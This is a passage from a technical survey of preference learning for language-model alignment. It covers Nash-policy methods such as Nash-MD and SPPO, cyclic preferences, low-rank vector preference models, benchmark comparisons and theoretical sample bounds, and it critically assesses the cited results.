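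### Finding the policy by self-play

Munos and colleagues propose Nash-MD, an algorithm that samples one response from the current policy and another from a mixture of the current policy and the reference model. It then uses the preference model's probability that the first response wins as the reward for an ordinary reinforcement learning step. They prove that the final policy converges to the penalised Nash policy when the policy can adjust each response's probability separately. A variant, Nash-EMA, samples the second response from a moving average of past policies instead.

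Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, build on a related method, self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), which repeats three steps:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Use the preference model to estimate each response's win rate against the whole sample.
3. Train the policy so that the log of each response's new probability divided by its old one is close to η × (win rate − 1/2), where η sets the step size.

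Suppose the policy gives the three responses in the 2/3 cycle probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%. Their win rates against the policy are 0.50, 0.43 and 0.57, so the next step favours response 3. As response 3 becomes more common, response 2 wins more often, and then response 1. The policy circles the equal mixture without settling on it, but the average of the policies over all rounds approaches it.

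Pulling each step towards the reference model stops the circling. Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, prove that with this pull and shrinking steps, the total KL divergence of the two players' policies from equilibrium is at most 16/(β²(T + 1)) after T rounds. With β = 0.1, this bound falls below 0.1 only after about 16,000 rounds. The language model experiments described below ran for three rounds, so we can infer little about them from the convergence theorems.

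### Two numbers instead of one

A preference model that reads both responses together is expensive to use. Comparing 100 responses takes 4,950 evaluations, while a reward model needs only 100. Its predictions can also depend on the order of the responses, even if the developer shuffles the order during training. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* avoids both problems with a low-rank general preference model, which processes each response once and gives it a short vector. In the simplest version, response i gets two numbers, aᵢ and bᵢ, and the log-odds of preferring response 1 to response 2 are

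ℓ(1,2) = a₁b₂ − b₁a₂.

Swapping the responses flips the sign, as it should. If b is 1 for every response, the formula becomes a₁ − a₂, which is the Bradley-Terry model.

Drawing each response as an arrow from the origin to the point (a, b) shows how the formula allows cycles. The log-odds equal the product of the two arrows' lengths times the sine of the angle from the first arrow to the second. Three arrows of length 0.89, spaced 120 degrees apart, make each response beat the next with log-odds of 0.69, which reproduces the 2/3 cycle exactly. With more than two numbers per response, the log-odds are the sum of several such terms. For n responses, 2n numbers per response are enough to represent any table of log-odds, but the experiments used at most eight numbers per response.

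On the artificial cycles described earlier, which switch between rating criteria, this model predicted 100% of held-out comparisons correctly. Four Bradley-Terry models scored between 50% and 63%. The best possible score for a Bradley-Terry model was 67%, because any ranking of three responses agrees with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle. Three of the four came close to that limit, although the paper likens their scores to random guessing. The test shows that the formula can learn cycles, but it does not measure how often people's preferences form them.

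### Separating the score from the cycle

A single pair of numbers cannot represent a cycle together with a response that beats every member of it. An arrow beats only those within the next half-turn, while the arrows in a cycle go all the way round. Huang and colleagues therefore add an ordinary score:

ℓ(1,2) = (r₁ − r₂) + (a₁b₂ − b₁a₂).

The first part is transitive, and a response with a high enough r beats everything in the cycle. The second part captures the cycle and can also use longer vectors. This resembles the earlier split of log-odds into score differences and a cyclic remainder.

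They also claim that no fixed vector length is enough for the model without a separate score. Their proof considers only repeating the cycle in every pair of numbers. But the cycle fits into a single pair, leaving a second pair free for the dominant response, as in their own example with four numbers per response. The separate score may speed up learning, but their proof does not show that it is necessary.

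The split fully separates the transitive and cyclic parts only if the cyclic part favours no response on average, which requires the vectors to average to zero. Huang and colleagues checked one trained model, whose vectors had length 1, and found an average of about (0.13, −0.51). Part of the ranking was therefore in the cyclic part, so a developer cannot treat r as the complete transitive score.

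The first experiment used cycles constructed from UltraFeedback ratings, plus a fourth response that beat the other three. Both kinds of model first learned to recognise the dominant response, which raised accuracy from 50% to 75%, and then learned the cycle. The model with a separate score completed the first stage faster. Among the models without a score, the version with only two numbers per response failed to learn the cycle.

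### Comparisons on ordinary preference data

Results on data without constructed cycles are more relevant to most developers. The table shows average accuracy on two benchmarks after training on about 80,000 public preference pairs. For the vector models, it shows accuracy at the best vector length tried.

| Benchmark and base model | Bradley-Terry | Vectors only | Score plus vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
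| RewardBench, Gemma 2B | 74.9% | 82.3% | – |
| RewardBench, Llama 3.1 8B | 90.6% | 91.9% | – |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma 2B | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| RewardBench 2, Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

The RewardBench results come from *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* and the RewardBench 2 results from Huang and colleagues. The gains over Bradley-Terry are below two percentage points in every row but the first. When Huang and colleagues removed components of their model one at a time, accuracy rose in three of 12 variants, one of which reached 71.3%, higher than their best complete model. They highlight questions with several equally good answers, where their larger model beats Bradley-Terry by one question out of 102.

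Both benchmarks also fix in advance which answers are right, so a model may score higher for reasons other than representing cyclic preferences. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, trained a classifier that reads both responses together. It beat a Bradley-Terry model by about seven points on reasoning questions, but the two differed by at most two points in every other category. Mathematics and code have correct answers, so cyclic preferences are unlikely to explain the gap on reasoning questions. The classifier may do better because reading two solutions side by side makes errors easier to find.

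Results for trained policies are also mixed. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, policies trained with the vector model had a higher win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark than those trained with Bradley-Terry in all 12 comparisons. But their answers were also longer in all 12, and their length-corrected win rate was lower in 10.

Huang and colleagues report a length-corrected win rate of 44.75% for their full method, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, compared with 43.0% for their preference model with standard SPPO. The full method changes the weights on the transitive and cyclic parts each round, from 2 and 0 in the first round to 1.58 and 0.42 in the third and last. Most of the training signal therefore came from the transitive part, which is an ordinary score, so the improvement is weak evidence that modelling cycles helps.

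AI judges chose the winners in these policy tests. Tang and colleagues found that a vector model predicted Chatbot Arena votes slightly worse than Elo ratings did. Their result is more direct evidence about human votes, although it pools them over prompts.

### How many comparisons are enough

The main sample bounds for Nash policies replace the Bradley-Terry assumption with a weaker one, that the true preference probabilities belong to some known class of functions. Ye and colleagues study a fixed dataset of n comparisons. Their algorithm keeps every preference model that fits the data nearly as well as the best one, then picks the policy with the best worst case over those models and all rivals. With probability at least 1 − δ, its value falls short of the Nash policy's by at most

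4 × √(2C log(|𝒫|/δ) / n).

Here |𝒫| is the number of preference models in the class, and C measures how well the dataset covers comparisons between the Nash policy and any rival. With a million candidate models and C = 1, about 54,000 comparisons guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence. If the KL penalty is negligible, no rival then beats the learned policy more than 60% of the time.

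Ye and colleagues doubt that C is anywhere near 1 for language models. They cite training runs in which the policy's probability for a response averaged more than exp(25), or 70 billion, times the reference model's. This is a reason to collect new comparisons during training. Wang and colleagues analyse that setting, in which the algorithm chooses what to compare and so needs no coverage condition. When a whole response counts as one action, their bound on the number of comparisons grows as

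d log|𝒫| / ε²,

apart from logarithmic factors. Here ε is the allowed error, and d is the eluder dimension, roughly the largest number of times that the data so far can leave the next comparison uncertain. With d = 100, a million candidate models and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 140,000, before an unspecified constant.

More recent bounds use the KL penalty to get faster rates. With the penalty, a small error in the estimated preferences moves the policy only a little, and a small move away from the optimum lowers the objective by only about the square of the move's size. The shortfall can therefore shrink as 1/n instead of 1/√n.

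*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves this rate for a simple method that fits the preference model and uses its Nash policy directly. The data only have to cover the reference model's responses, because the penalty keeps each response's probability within a factor of exp(1/β) of the reference model's. But the rate's constant grows as exp(8/β), and is about 95,000 when β is 1 and about 10³⁹ when β is 0.1.

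Zhang and colleagues reduce this dependence to 1/β + 1/β³, which is 2 when β is 1 and 1,010 when β is 0.1. But the data must then cover every comparison between the Nash policy and a rival policy, the kind of coverage that Ye and colleagues consider unrealistic.

*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies online learning with a low-rank model like the vector model above. Its bound on the total shortfall over T rounds grows only as (log T)², for KL and many other penalties. But the bound also grows with the fourth power of the number of features, and the available responses must vary in every feature direction. A second algorithm's bound replaces that fourth power with the square root of the rank, but grows as √T.

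### Which errors remain

A flexible preference model removes the misspecification floor but has more parameters to estimate. In the earlier example with 4,096 features, replacing each score with a vector of eight numbers raises the estimation error from about 2,048/n to about 16,400/n. With the 2/3 cycle's floor of 0.057, the vector model becomes more accurate than the Bradley-Terry model only above roughly 250,000 comparisons. With the milder ordered example's floor of 0.004, it needs about 3.6 million. Regularisation could reduce these data requirements, but they help explain why the richer models gain so little on 80,000 pairs.

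The preference model can also be wrong. All five theoretical papers assume that the model class contains the true preferences. If people's preferences combine a cycle with a dominant response, a model with two numbers per response has an error that more data won't remove. A larger class would remove this error but need more comparisons.

Other errors don't depend on the choice model. If annotators favour confident mistakes in direct comparisons, the Nash policy will too. It also can't account for a minority's stronger preferences, because comparisons don't record how strong a preference is, so the unavoidable loss of average utility described earlier remains.

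### Objections

Some apparent cycles are only noise, and a preference model may learn them. With true scores of 2, 1 and 0, single votes on the three pairs form a cycle 13% of the time, as calculated earlier. A policy trained on this cycle would choose the three responses equally often and lose to the best one 70% of the time. More data solves this problem, since with 25 votes per pair the majorities form a false cycle less than once in 10,000 times.

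Inattention is harder to deal with because it can persist however much data is collected. In the earlier example, where people notice a mistake in response 2 only when they see response 1 beside it, a Nash policy helps because it correctly chooses response 1. But annotators rarely see that pair, so the preference model would also need more targeted data.

Developers may not want a policy that gives different answers to the same question. Someone who asks about a drug dose twice should get the same advice. Without a penalty, a Nash policy has to randomise only when every response loses to some other response, and language models usually sample their answers anyway. If a preference cycle comes from groups with different needs, mixing is still crude, because many people get an answer meant for someone else. Asking users what they need would serve them better than a Nash policy or a single reward.

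A preference model takes both responses as input, so it can learn that people judge near-copies differently from unrelated answers. It still can't predict how adding a third option changes people's choices. In the earlier example from Xu and colleagues, response 3 loses both of its pairwise comparisons, so the Nash policy never produces it, even though people choose it most often when they see all three.

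Finally, scores take less compute to use and are easier to inspect. A developer can sort responses by reward and look for a pattern, such as unusually long answers at the top. Vector models take about as much compute to run as a reward model, but their individual numbers have no obvious meaning. A developer can instead sort responses by their average win rate against a fixed set of other responses. The order may change with the set, so the check is worth repeating with a second one.
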